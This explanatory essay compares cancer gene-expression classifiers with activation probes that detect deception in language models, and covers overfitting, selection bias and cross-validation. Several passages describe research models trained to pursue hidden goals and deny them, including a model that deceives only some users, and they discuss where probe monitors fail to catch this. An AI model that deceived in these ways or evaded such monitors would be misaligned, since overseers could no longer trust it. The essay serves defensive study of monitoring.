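# What genomics' failures with small-sample classifiers teach about safety claims based on activation probes

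## Gene-expression classifiers, activation probes and the claims made for them

A gene-expression classifier is a rule that uses measurements of gene activity in a tissue sample to predict something about the patient, such as which type of leukaemia they have or whether a breast tumour is likely to spread. An activation probe is a rule of much the same mathematical form. It uses numbers that a language model computes internally while processing text to predict something about the model, such as whether it is lying.

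From about 2000, cancer researchers built many gene-expression classifiers, usually from thousands of genes and a few dozen patients. The near-perfect accuracy reported for a good number of them did not hold up. AI safety researchers now often train probes under similar conditions, with the number of measured quantities, or features (p), much greater than the number of examples (n). Some of what went wrong in genomics therefore applies to probes, but some of it may not, because a probe researcher can often generate more data and experiment directly on the model.

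### From microarray to treatment decision

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of RNA from a gene is that gene's expression level. A microarray estimates thousands of these levels at once, using a chip that carries thousands to millions of known fragments of genetic material, according to *Microarray Technology*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The method dates from 1995, according to *Transcriptomics in Toxicogenomics, Part I*. Researchers copy the RNA from a tissue sample into DNA, attach a fluorescent dye and wash the result over the chip. Each strand sticks to the fragment with the complementary sequence. A laser makes the dye glow, and researchers use the brightness of each fragment's spot to estimate how much of the matching RNA the sample held. The estimates form a table with one row per patient and one column per gene.

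A signature is a set of genes from that table with a rule for combining them into a prediction. In *Molecular Classification of Cancer* (1999), Golub, Slonim and colleagues built one to distinguish two acute leukaemias that need different drugs. They measured the expression of 6,817 genes in 38 patients, 27 with the lymphoblastic type and 11 with the myeloid type. They ranked the genes by how closely expression tracked the diagnosis and kept the top 50. For each gene, they computed the midpoint *m* between its average levels in the two types, and a weight *w* that was larger the better the gene separated them. In a new sample with expression level *x*, the gene contributed *w*(*x* − *m*), whose sign indicated one leukaemia or the other. The method added up the contributions for each type and predicted the type with the larger total, but gave no diagnosis if the margin was too small.

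The signature made confident predictions for 29 of 34 new samples, and all 29 were correct. But the two leukaemias are easy to tell apart, since roughly 1,100 genes correlated with the distinction more strongly than expected by chance. When Golub and colleagues tried to predict which of 15 adult patients would respond to chemotherapy, they found no strong signature.

Doctors nonetheless most wanted to predict the future course of a disease. Genome Biology's *Breast cancer prognosis* (2002) reported that Laura van 't Veer and colleagues had derived a 70-gene signature for poor prognosis from a study of around 100 breast tumours and 25,000 genes. Most such signatures share a basic form. In *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, Simon (2003) wrote it as a weighted sum of the chosen genes' expression levels, which the user compares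 with a fixed threshold.

Oncotype DX, a commercial test for early breast cancer, combines the expression levels of 21 genes into a score that estimates the risk of the cancer returning elsewhere in the body within ten years. According to the US Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a score below 18 is low risk, 18 to 30 is intermediate and 31 or more is high, assuming the patient is already taking hormonal treatment. A patient with a low score may decide with her doctor to skip chemotherapy and avoid its toxic effects, but if the score is wrongly low, she goes without a treatment she needed.

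### From activation to probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each activation has 8,192 coordinates.

To train a probe, researchers collect responses from the model and label each one, say 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. They run the responses through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. In one typical recipe, from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), they average the activations over all tokens of the response and rescale each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance. Each response is now a single row of p numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₚ, and a linear probe scores it as

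score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₚ + *b*

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability that the response is deceptive, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Training fits these probabilities to the labels by adjusting the weights *w* and offset *b* to minimize a total penalty. Each deceptive response adds −log(probability) to the total, and each honest one adds −log(1 − probability). A deceptive response given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one given 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. The total usually also includes a penalty for large weights. The user then picks a threshold above which the probe flags a response.

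This is the same weighted sum as Simon's, usually without the step of choosing genes, though some probe researchers do select features. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested one probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes an activation into many thousands of learned directions, few of them active at once. They kept the 1,024 directions whose average activity differed most between the two classes, much as Golub and colleagues kept their 50 genes. For their honesty task on Llama-3.3-70B, the imbalanced design had 340 negative examples and, at the low end, between one and ten positive ones. Each activation has 8,192 coordinates, so p is much greater than n.

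The main reason to look inside a model, rather than only read its output, is that a deceptive model might produce the same text as an honest one. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built such a case in *Telling FIBS*. They took two fine-tuned models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Given one false denial and one true one, their probe scored the false one higher 99.5% of the time. They also argue that written reasoning, which many monitors now rely on, is fragile evidence, because training can accidentally put pressure on it and models are getting better at working without it.

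The other reason is that a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, which computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with language models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in the same prompts. The best probes did about as well at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since put probes of this kind into its Gemini products.

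### Measuring how well a classifier works

Researchers fit a classifier on a training set and measure it on a test set of examples not used in the fitting. When examples are scarce, they often use cross-validation instead: they split the data into parts, train on all parts but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. In the extreme version, each part is a single patient. Golub and colleagues did this with their 38 patients, building a new 50-gene predictor each time. The predictors gave firm diagnoses for 36 patients, all correct. As Simon stressed, the left-out patient must not influence any step in building the predictor, including the choice of genes.

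Papers on probes often report two measures of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of positives that the classifier catches at the threshold where it wrongly flags a given share of negatives.

Suppose a probe gives four deceptive responses the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The deceptive response scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest response, so the AUROC is 0.85. If the operator accepts one false alarm among the five honest responses, the threshold can sit just above 0.4. The probe then catches three of the four deceptive responses, a recall of 75% at a 20% false positive rate. If the operator accepts no false alarms, the threshold has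 to rise to just above 0.7, and recall drops to 50%. Monitors that process a lot of traffic need a false positive rate far below 20%, and many papers report recall at 1%. With fewer than a hundred honest responses, a single false alarm exceeds that rate.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same system. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on AI agents that were given an ordinary job and, in some runs, a hidden side task. On one set of tasks, their strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, and the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions reached 97.7%, so the two looked about equally good. At a 1% false positive rate, however, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a text monitor did on the largest Qwen model they studied. They set each threshold using the negative examples in the test set, so an operator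 who had to choose it in advance might not get exactly 1%.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People use probe results to support at least three claims. The most modest is that the model represents some state, meaning that its activations carry information about it. A high AUROC on held-out examples is good evidence for this if a control, such as the same probe trained on shuffled labels, does much worse. It is not evidence that the model uses the information. Belinkov (2021) points out in the review *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so what the probe detects may not affect the model's behaviour. To find out whether it does, they have to intervene. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers subtract from each activation its component along the probe's weight vector and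 check whether the model's behaviour changes. If nothing changes, the model may still have the same information stored elsewhere. Cancer researchers had no comparable option, since they could not switch off 50 genes in a patient and observe the effect.

A company that wants an alarm needs a different claim: that the monitor catches a stated share of cases at a stated rate of false alarms. This claim depends heavily on whether the test cases resemble the ones the monitor will meet, and hardly at all on whether the model uses the information. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones. Results for deception vary even more, and the AUROCs that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites from earlier work range from 0.999 down to 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A recall figure with no description of the test cases is therefore a poor guide to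 how the monitor will perform in use.

The hardest claim to support is that a model is not being deceptive when the probe raises no alarm. The probe would need a low miss rate on every form the deception might take, including forms nobody has an example of. Barez and colleagues include two versions of this inference in their list of inappropriate uses of probing: concluding that a property is absent because a probe detects it poorly, and judging a model's safety from probe results.

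An experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows how the inference can fail even with a good probe. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free-tier users. When the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When it marked the user as free-tier, the probe flagged 2% of the same model's denials. The researchers suggest that in the free-tier role the model may not "believe" that it has the goal, in which case the probe made no mistake. An auditor who had asked only as a free-tier user would still have been misled about the model.

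Doctors rely on this last kind of claim when they let a patient with a low Oncotype DX score skip chemotherapy. The test's developers could check the claim because they had stored tissue from 668 patients whose later outcomes were recorded. The cancer came back significantly less often in patients with low scores than in those with high scores. There is usually no comparable record of outcomes for a model that may be hiding something.

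### How the two fields line up

| Genomics | Probes | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Response | Researchers can generate more responses |
| Gene | Activation coordinate | A gene has a known sequence and often a known function |
| Hospital cohort | Setting: a group of examples produced in one way | Researchers can design new settings |
| Laboratory batch | Prompt template | Anyone can read a template and vary it |
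| Clinical outcome | Label | A relapse is an event; "deceptive" depends on a definition |

The first row matters most for comparing p with n. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 163,016 transcripts, far more than the number of coordinates in an activation and thousands of times more than Golub's 38 patients. But the transcripts come from 28 families, each with its own topic or format, so 28 may be the more appropriate value of n for judging how the probe will perform in a setting not represented in its training data.

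Genomics mostly avoided the difficulty in the last row. Hollinsworth and colleagues label a response as a knowing falsehood when the model asserts something it believes to be false, so they have to infer what the model believes. In most of their training data, they infer this from the conversation itself, for instance when a tool has just returned a result that contradicts what the model says next.

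### The course of events in genomics

The leukaemia signature of 1999 and the breast cancer signature of 2002 led to many similar studies. By 2003 Simon was warning that many articles in the most prominent journals made invalid claims because of faulty cross-validation. Some signatures passed further testing and became products. Others were used on patients too early, including tests that Duke University used to assign chemotherapy in three clinical trials and later judged invalid. That episode led the US National Cancer Institute to ask for an independent review of how such tests should move from the laboratory to a trial, and the Institute of Medicine published its recommendations in 2012.

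## Why a classifier with more features than examples can fit any labels

A linear rule with at least as many features as training examples can almost always reproduce their labels exactly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Cancer researchers usually had more features than examples. Simon, Lam and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of Gene Expression Data Using BRB-Array Tools*, warned that when features far outnumber examples, one can always build a model that fits random data perfectly, and that such a model is useless for new patients. The reason is geometric, so the same is true of classifiers trained on activations.

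### Counting the labellings

Each example can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A linear rule divides that space with a flat boundary (a line for two features, a hyperplane for more) and classifies everything on one side as positive. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n examples as positive or negative. A labelling is linearly separable if some flat boundary has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other.

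Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the number of separable labellings for boundaries that pass through the origin:

separable labellings = 2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, p − 1)]

Here C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a, and it is zero when k is larger than a. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no point in any group of p or fewer is an exact weighted sum of the others. Noisy measurements nearly always meet this condition unless the dataset contains duplicates. The offset *b* in a probe's formula acts as an extra feature, so including it raises p by one.

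For example, the four corners of a square can be given two labels in 16 ways. With two features and an offset, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings. The two exceptions give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding points one at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points under some labelling can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that produce two is the number separable in p − 1 dimensions. If S(n, p) is the number of separable labellings of n points in p dimensions, then S(n + 1, p) = S(n, p)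 + S(n, p − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives Cover's sum.

The share of labellings that are separable also equals the probability of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. Suppose a researcher has 60 examples and 4,096 features, the width of an activation in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Because 59 tosses always give fewer than 4,096 heads, all 2⁶⁰ labellings (about a billion billion) are separable. Algebra gives the same result, because requiring a score of exactly +1 on each positive example and −1 on each negative one produces 60 equations in 4,096 unknown weights, which always have a solution. The classifier can therefore reach perfect training accuracy whatever the labels are, so that accuracy is no evidence that the activations encode them.

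With 60 examples and 30 features, the share of labelings that a linear classifier can fit perfectly equals the chance of fewer than 30 heads in 59 tosses, which is exactly half. Adding an offset raises the share to about 60%. With only 10 features and no offset, it is about one in 38 million, so a perfect fit would be strong evidence of a real pattern.

The change becomes more abrupt as the numbers grow. Cover put the capacity of a linear rule at two examples per adjustable weight. With 4,096 features and no offset, a rule can fit nearly every labelling of 7,800 examples but almost no labelling of 8,600. Golub and colleagues had 38 leukaemia patients and 6,817 genes, far more genes than a linear rule needs to fit any labelling of that many patients. The 50 genes they kept still outnumbered the patients.

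Cover also studied new examples, calling one ambiguous if two boundaries that fit the training data put it on opposite sides. With 60 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, practically every new example is ambiguous. When p is large and the labels are random, half of new examples are still ambiguous with three training examples per feature, and a tenth with eleven. Real classifiers can need much less data, since researchers trained a useful one on 38 patients.

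### Why learning is still possible

Cover set aside the facts that examples of the same class tend to cluster together in real data and that many training methods place the boundary roughly midway between the clusters. They usually do this with regularization, which penalizes large weights.

Logistic regression needs this penalty when some set of weights separates the classes. Doubling those weights moves every predicted probability closer to its label, so the total error keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when such weights exist for normally distributed features. If the labels are random and evenly split, the threshold is p/n = ½, the same as Cover's. If 90% of the labels are the same, it drops to about 0.255, so a rule can fit random labels even with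 almost four examples per feature. Probes for rare behaviour often have labels at least that uneven.

A real relationship between features and labels further lowers the number of features needed to separate the classes perfectly, so a perfect fit does not prove that the classifier has only memorized noise. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) describes an intermediate range of sample sizes in which the number of features and the strength of the signal together make the classes separable.

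With a penalty, training selects one of the infinitely many rules that fit. If the penalty is heavy and the classes are the same size, the weights are nearly proportional to the average positive example minus the average negative one. The leukaemia signature of Golub and colleagues weighted its genes in much the same way.

Even this restrained rule fits random labels. Suppose there are 30 examples in each class and 4,096 independent features with a standard deviation of 1. Each training example is part of its own class's average, which shifts its score in the right direction by about 4,096/30, or 137. The other 59 examples shift the score up or down by only about 16. The rule therefore gets every training example right but does no better than chance on new ones. Regularization helps by choosing a rule that will do well on new examples if there is a signal to find, but it does not make training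 accuracy trustworthy.

How well it does depends on the distance Δ between the true centres of the two classes, in standard deviations. If n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative training examples, the accuracy on new examples, half of them positive, is roughly

accuracy ≈ Φ( ½Δ² / √(Δ² + p/n₊ + p/n₋) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The terms p/n₊ and p/n₋ come from errors in the two averages, which build up across features. With 30 examples per class, the formula gives the following results.

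| Distance between class centres | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with 4,096 independent features | Accuracy with 60 independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 85% | 99.8% |

A researcher can learn from few examples if the signal is strong, or if the features vary in far fewer independent ways than there are features. Both conditions hold to some degree for genes and activations.

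### Correlated features and effective dimension

Cells switch on many genes in groups, so the expression levels of those genes rise and fall together. In *rCUR*, a paper on software for selecting representative measurements, 250 of the about 22,300 gene measurements per sample reproduced the main trends in a collection of 5,372 human samples. But such results can make gene expression look simpler than it is. Lenz, Müller and colleagues (2016) re-examined large collections of this kind in *Principal components analysis and the reported low intrinsic dimensionality of gene expression* and found more independent linear directions than earlier work had reported.

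Activations are also correlated, and estimates of their effective dimension vary just as much. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) examined six language models with activations of roughly 5,000 coordinates and found that 30 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) put the effective rank of the main activations in Llama-3.1-8B at around 90% of the full number of dimensions. The two papers used different measures and different text. A few directions can account for most of the variation while thousands of others each account for a little.

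Correlation between features does not stop a rule from fitting arbitrary labels. As Candès and Sur point out, stretching or mixing the features leaves separable data separable, as long as no feature becomes an exact combination of the others. An unpenalized rule can use a direction with very little variation by giving it a huge weight, but a penalty on large weights discourages this. In ridge regression, which predicts a number under the same kind of penalty, a direction with variance λ counts as λ/(λ + α) of a free parameter, where α is the strength of the penalty. If the variance is nine times α, the direction counts as 0.9 of a parameter, and if it is a ninth of α, as 0.1. Adding these fractions gives the effective number of parameters, which can be far below p.

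This only helps if the label lies along high-variance directions, which is not guaranteed in language models. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured the final layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal component. The ratio is 1 if one direction holds all the variance and p if every direction holds the same amount. For the small version of GPT-2, it was 1.4. Yet keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29.3 to 269. In other models, whose variance was spread more widely, the high-variance directions were roughly the ones the computation depended on. A penalized probe could therefore miss a state that a model like GPT-2 encodes in a low-variance direction,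 and the probe's poor accuracy would not show that the state was absent.

### Strong and weak signals

In genomics, the strength of the signal depended heavily on what was being predicted. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, cite a breast cancer study of 7,650 genes, 606 of which differed between tumours with and without the oestrogen receptor, a protein that helps determine treatment. Only 137 genes differed by tumour grade, 11 by whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and 3 by tumour size. A method that predicts receptor status well with a few dozen patients may fail on a harder question with the same patients and genes.

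Probe researchers have an advantage over genomics researchers because training shapes a model's activations so that later layers can use them to predict text, whereas a gene panel measures whatever the cell is doing. Many properties of text end up close to a single direction in the activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested this with singular and plural words in Pythia-70m, a small research model with 512 coordinates per activation. A linear probe with 513 parameters averaged 91.9% accuracy across the two classes. A quadratic probe, which also uses products of coordinates, had 131,841 parameters and averaged 91.7%. Simon and colleagues had noted the same pattern for genes, where simple classifiers generally did at least as well as complex ones.

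Accuracy can also improve with more data even when examples are far fewer than features. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained probes on activations with 5,376 coordinates. As the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then 852, the score on one control task rose from 0.39 to 0.62 and then 0.75. The paper still warns that such probes can overfit substantially, and that success on the controls does not guarantee that they are sensitive enough to every kind of content. For example, a model may encode grammatical number along a single direction but deception along several, or in no consistent way.

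### Training with a handful of positive examples

Examples are likely to be scarcest for serious misbehaviour, since a developer may have thousands of records of a model acting normally and only a few of it misbehaving. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the normal records can make up for the lack of bad ones. They trained 13 probe variants on one to ten positive examples, and compared a balanced design, with as many negatives as positives, to an imbalanced one that used every available negative.

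One task was to recognize spam in emails from the energy company Enron, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-9b and up to 1,750 negative examples. The other used MASK, an honesty benchmark, with Llama-3.3-70B and 340 negative examples. In MASK, the model first answers a neutral question, which establishes its belief, and is then pressured to answer differently. The researchers kept only cases in which the model could give the right answer. For spam, these were emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked.

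The probes' held-out test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives. The email probes were also tested on data from a different source, spam text messages. The table shows the average change from using all the negatives instead of a balanced set, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test set | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
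|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email spam | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The earlier formula suggests why adding negatives helps only up to a point. With five examples in each class, the error term is p/5 + p/5. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 almost eliminates the second half but doesn't change the first, which comes from the five positives. With 100 positives, both halves are already small, so adding negatives helps less.

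The results were less encouraging on SMS, where recall fell slightly at the strict false-alarm rate a monitor would need. The extra negatives were all ordinary emails, and learning more precisely what ordinary email looks like did not reliably help with text messages.

Genomics researchers had already found the same trade-off. Blagus and Lusa (2010), in *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, trained classifiers to predict oestrogen-receptor status from as few as five receptor-negative tumours and up to 45 receptor-positive ones. For most classifiers, the larger unbalanced set gave a higher AUROC than a balanced subset, as with the probes. But at their default thresholds, with 20 receptor-positive and five receptor-negative tumours, every classifier identified more than 90% of the positive tumours and only about 20% to 60% of the negative ones. Extra examples of the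 common class can improve how a classifier ranks cases while making its yes-or-no answers worse, so the user has to set the threshold separately. Tyagi and Heimersheim also gave the rare class more weight when training most of their probes.

### Making more positives

Another remedy is to generate more examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini their one to ten real spam emails and asked it for new and varied ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam emails this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, average performance got worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. The researchers suspect that the probes were learning GPT-4o mini's style, and when they read the synthetic emails, they found some that were very similar to each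 other. Probes built on sparse autoencoders, however, kept improving.

Cancer researchers used a cruder version of this idea called SMOTE, which creates an artificial patient at a random point on the line between two similar real patients from the rare class. Blagus and Lusa showed that with many more genes than patients, the artificial patients have the same average as the real ones but only about two thirds of the variance. The artificial patients therefore add almost nothing to a classifier based on averages, and they make the rare class look more uniform than it is. Most of the classifiers Blagus and Lusa tested barely benefited from SMOTE, and discarding patients from the larger class usually worked as well or better.

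A language model can do more than SMOTE because it was trained on a great deal of other spam and can add variety that the original emails lack. That advantage depends on its training data covering the subject. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that if a misaligned superintelligence were the only system able to produce examples of its own misalignment, people could not easily check the quality or variety of those examples.

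### Model size, and how far spam is from misalignment

Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples to spot spam with the same accuracy. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The trend was clearest with one to ten positives, but it was not perfectly steady, and on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion one. Larger models also have wider activations, with 5,120 coordinates in the largest model tested and 1,024 in the smallest. If the ratio of features to examples decided how well a probe works, the larger models should have done worse. A cleaner representation of spam seems to have outweighed the extra dimensions.

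The spam experiments show that a few positives can be enough when the model already represents the concept well and the new cases resemble the training cases. They give little evidence about whether a model represents its own rare misalignment in an equally accessible way. Spam is a property of text that someone else wrote, and the researchers made sure that Gemma could recognize it by removing every email the model misjudged. The honesty task is closer to the real problem because the model produces the false answers itself. But those answers all come from the same kind of pressure, and the researchers can elicit them on demand. A developer's three real incidents might share one cause, and the next incident might have a different one. Even moving from email to text messages, a much smaller change, removed most of the benefit of extra negatives.

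### Why a held-out test still works

A test on new examples is still valid when features outnumber training examples. Once the rule is fixed, it classifies each new example either correctly or incorrectly. If its true accuracy is *a* and there are *m* independent test examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*). This doesn't depend on the number of features, so measuring accuracy to a given precision takes no more test patients for a rule built from 6,817 genes than for an equally accurate rule built from three.

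Some linear rule would have fitted the 38 leukaemia patients in Golub and colleagues' training set, however they had been labelled. But random guessing would match the signature's 29 correct predictions on new samples only about once in 540 million attempts. Such a result is good evidence that a signature works for patients like those tested, provided that the test samples played no part in choosing the genes, the settings or the threshold.

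## Choosing features and settings with the test data

Researchers can easily let test data influence a classifier by accident. If they rank genes using data from every patient, then build a classifier from the best ones and test it, they have already used the test patients' outcomes to choose the genes. This makes the measured accuracy too high, an error statisticians call selection bias. Probe researchers run the same risk whenever they pick a layer or token position by looking at test scores.

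### The wrong and the right way to cross-validate

Take a study with 62 tissue samples and 2,000 genes. The flawed procedure has four steps:

1. Rank all 2,000 genes by how well they separate tumours from normal tissue in all 62 samples.
2. Keep the best few genes.
3. Leave out one sample, fit the weights of the chosen genes on the other 61, and classify the sample left out.
4. Repeat step 3 for every sample and report the share of mistakes.

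Step 3 is not a fair test, because the list of genes depends on the sample left out, even though the weights don't. Among thousands of genes, some match the labels by chance, and step 1 picks those that do so across all 62 samples, including the one left out later. If a study measured 6,000 genes and none had anything to do with the disease, about 300 would still differ between the two classes at the usual 5% significance level. Those genes would help classify the samples in the study but not new ones.

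In the correct procedure, the researcher leaves out one sample before doing anything else, then ranks all 2,000 genes on the remaining 61, keeps the best few, fits the weights and classifies the left-out sample. The researcher repeats this for each sample, ranking the full list of genes again each time. This is called external cross-validation, and Golub and colleagues used it for their 38 leukaemia patients.

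Each round usually produces a different list of genes, and so a different classifier. Simon explains that the final error rate describes the method of building a classifier, not any one of the classifiers built along the way. The researcher then applies the same method to all the samples and publishes the resulting classifier, which should do about as well on similar patients.

Simon, Radmacher, Dobbin and McShane measured the bias in 2003 using data with no signal. For each simulated dataset, they drew 20 profiles of 6,000 gene expression levels from a single distribution and arbitrarily assigned ten to each class. No classifier can beat guessing on new profiles from this distribution, so an accurate error estimate would be around ten mistakes out of 20. When they tested the classifier on the profiles used to build it, it made no mistakes in 98.2% of the datasets. Cross-validating only the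 steps after gene selection hardly helped, as the classifier still made no mistakes in 90.2% of them. When they repeated the gene selection in every round of cross-validation, the median rose to 11 mistakes. But individual results ranged from 0 to 20, so a single study of this size can be badly wrong even when the researchers do everything correctly.

### What correction did to published results

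In real data, some of the accuracy is genuine, so the bias is smaller. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) re-examined two public datasets. One had 2,000 genes measured in 40 colon tumours and 22 normal colon samples. The other, from Golub and colleagues, had 7,129 measurements for each of 72 leukaemia patients. An earlier paper had reported error rates of 6.5% for colon cancer and 0% for leukaemia using only three genes.

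Ambroise and McLachlan got the same figures when they added genes one at a time, choosing each by its effect on the leave-one-out error, and then reported that error. With external cross-validation, the error was about 15% for colon cancer and 5% for leukaemia. The 15% is for classifiers with about eight genes, so it isn't an exact correction of the three-gene result. The number of misclassified patients rose from four to about nine in the colon data, and from none to three or four in the leukaemia data.

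They also checked the correction on samples not used to select genes. They split the colon data into two halves of 31 samples, used one half to choose genes and fit the weights of a different classifier, and tested it on the other half. They did this 50 times. The average test error was never below 17.5%, however many genes they kept. External cross-validation within the training half predicted this error well, but ordinary cross-validation underestimated it.

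When Ambroise and McLachlan used all the samples, the bias was 10 to 15 percentage points for colon cancer but only 2 to 3 for leukaemia. The two leukaemias are easier to tell apart, so there were fewer errors and less room for feature selection to lower the estimated error rate. Six colon samples had doubtful labels, and without them the estimated bias was almost zero. But Ambroise and McLachlan point out that any classifier will look good if researchers remove the samples that are hard to classify.

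Van 't Veer and colleagues tested the 70-gene breast cancer signature both ways. Among the 44 patients who stayed free of the disease for five years, they misclassified 12 (27%) with the improper method and 18 (41%) with full cross-validation. They reported both error rates, but Simon notes that the higher one appeared only in supplementary material on a website and that the lower one got more attention.

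### An audit of the literature

Dupuy and Simon (2007), in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome and Guidelines*, checked how common such mistakes were. They found 90 studies published up to the end of 2004 that related gene expression to death, relapse or response to treatment in cancer patients, and examined the statistics in the 42 published in 2004. Of those 42 studies, 21 had at least one of three basic flaws.

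| Type of analysis | Flaw | Studies with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Finding genes linked to outcome | Inadequate or unclear control of false positives | 9 of 23 |
| Grouping patients by similar expression | Groups based on genes already chosen for their link to outcome, then presented as predicting outcome | 13 of 28 |
| Predicting outcome | Biased estimate of accuracy | 12 of 28 |

Grouping patients by genes already selected for their link to outcome is another form of selection bias. Dupuy and Simon showed this with 50 artificial patients and 10,000 genes of pure noise. When they grouped the patients using all the genes, the groups had no relation to outcome, but when they first kept only the genes that differed between patients who responded to treatment and those who did not, they got two groups that matched the outcome convincingly. A plot of activations could mislead in the same way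 if a researcher used the labels to choose which features to plot.

Of the 28 prediction studies, 13 used cross-validation, and in 12 of those the researchers had already used the test patients' outcomes, most often to select genes. The other 15 used a separate test set, and none had this problem. This mistake is harder to make with a separate test set because the researchers put the samples aside before they start. But these test sets were small, with a median of only 25 patients. The audit relied on what the papers described, so a team that tried several classifiers on its test set and mentioned only the best would have passed.

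These flaws were less common in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, but they still appeared in 10 of 20 articles from journals with impact factors between 6 and 10. Dupuy and Simon noted that a flaw in one analysis did not necessarily invalidate the rest of the paper.

### Choosing among settings and methods

A team can repeat gene selection correctly in every round and still get a biased result if it tries several settings and reports the error of the best one. If all the settings are equally good, their measured errors will still differ by chance, and the lowest will usually be below the true error. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give the probability of this as 1 − (½)ᴷ for K settings with independent errors, each as likely to be too low as too high. With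 ten settings, the probability is 99.9%.

A simulation measured how far cross-validated error can fall below the true error when the same cross-validation is used to choose a method's settings. Each dataset had 40 artificial patients, 20 in each class, and 6,000 genes of noise, so the true error was 50%. One method had a single setting, which controlled how many genes it used, and its lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8%. The other was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. It had two settings, and its three genes were correctly chosen again in every round of cross-validation. Its lowest error still averaged 41.7%, and was below 30% on 22.2% of the datasets.

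The solution is nested cross-validation, which treats the search for the best setting as part of building the classifier:

1. Leave out one patient.
2. Using only the other 39, run a complete cross-validation for every setting and pick the best.
3. Build a classifier from the 39 patients with that setting and classify the patient left out.
4. Repeat for every patient.

Nested cross-validation of the method with one setting gave an average error of 54.2% on the noise data. The error is slightly above 50% because leaving out a patient makes that patient's class the smaller one in the training data, so the classifier is slightly less likely to predict it. On data where ten genes differed between the classes, nested cross-validation of the support vector machine gave an error of 35.3%, close to the true error of 32.0%.

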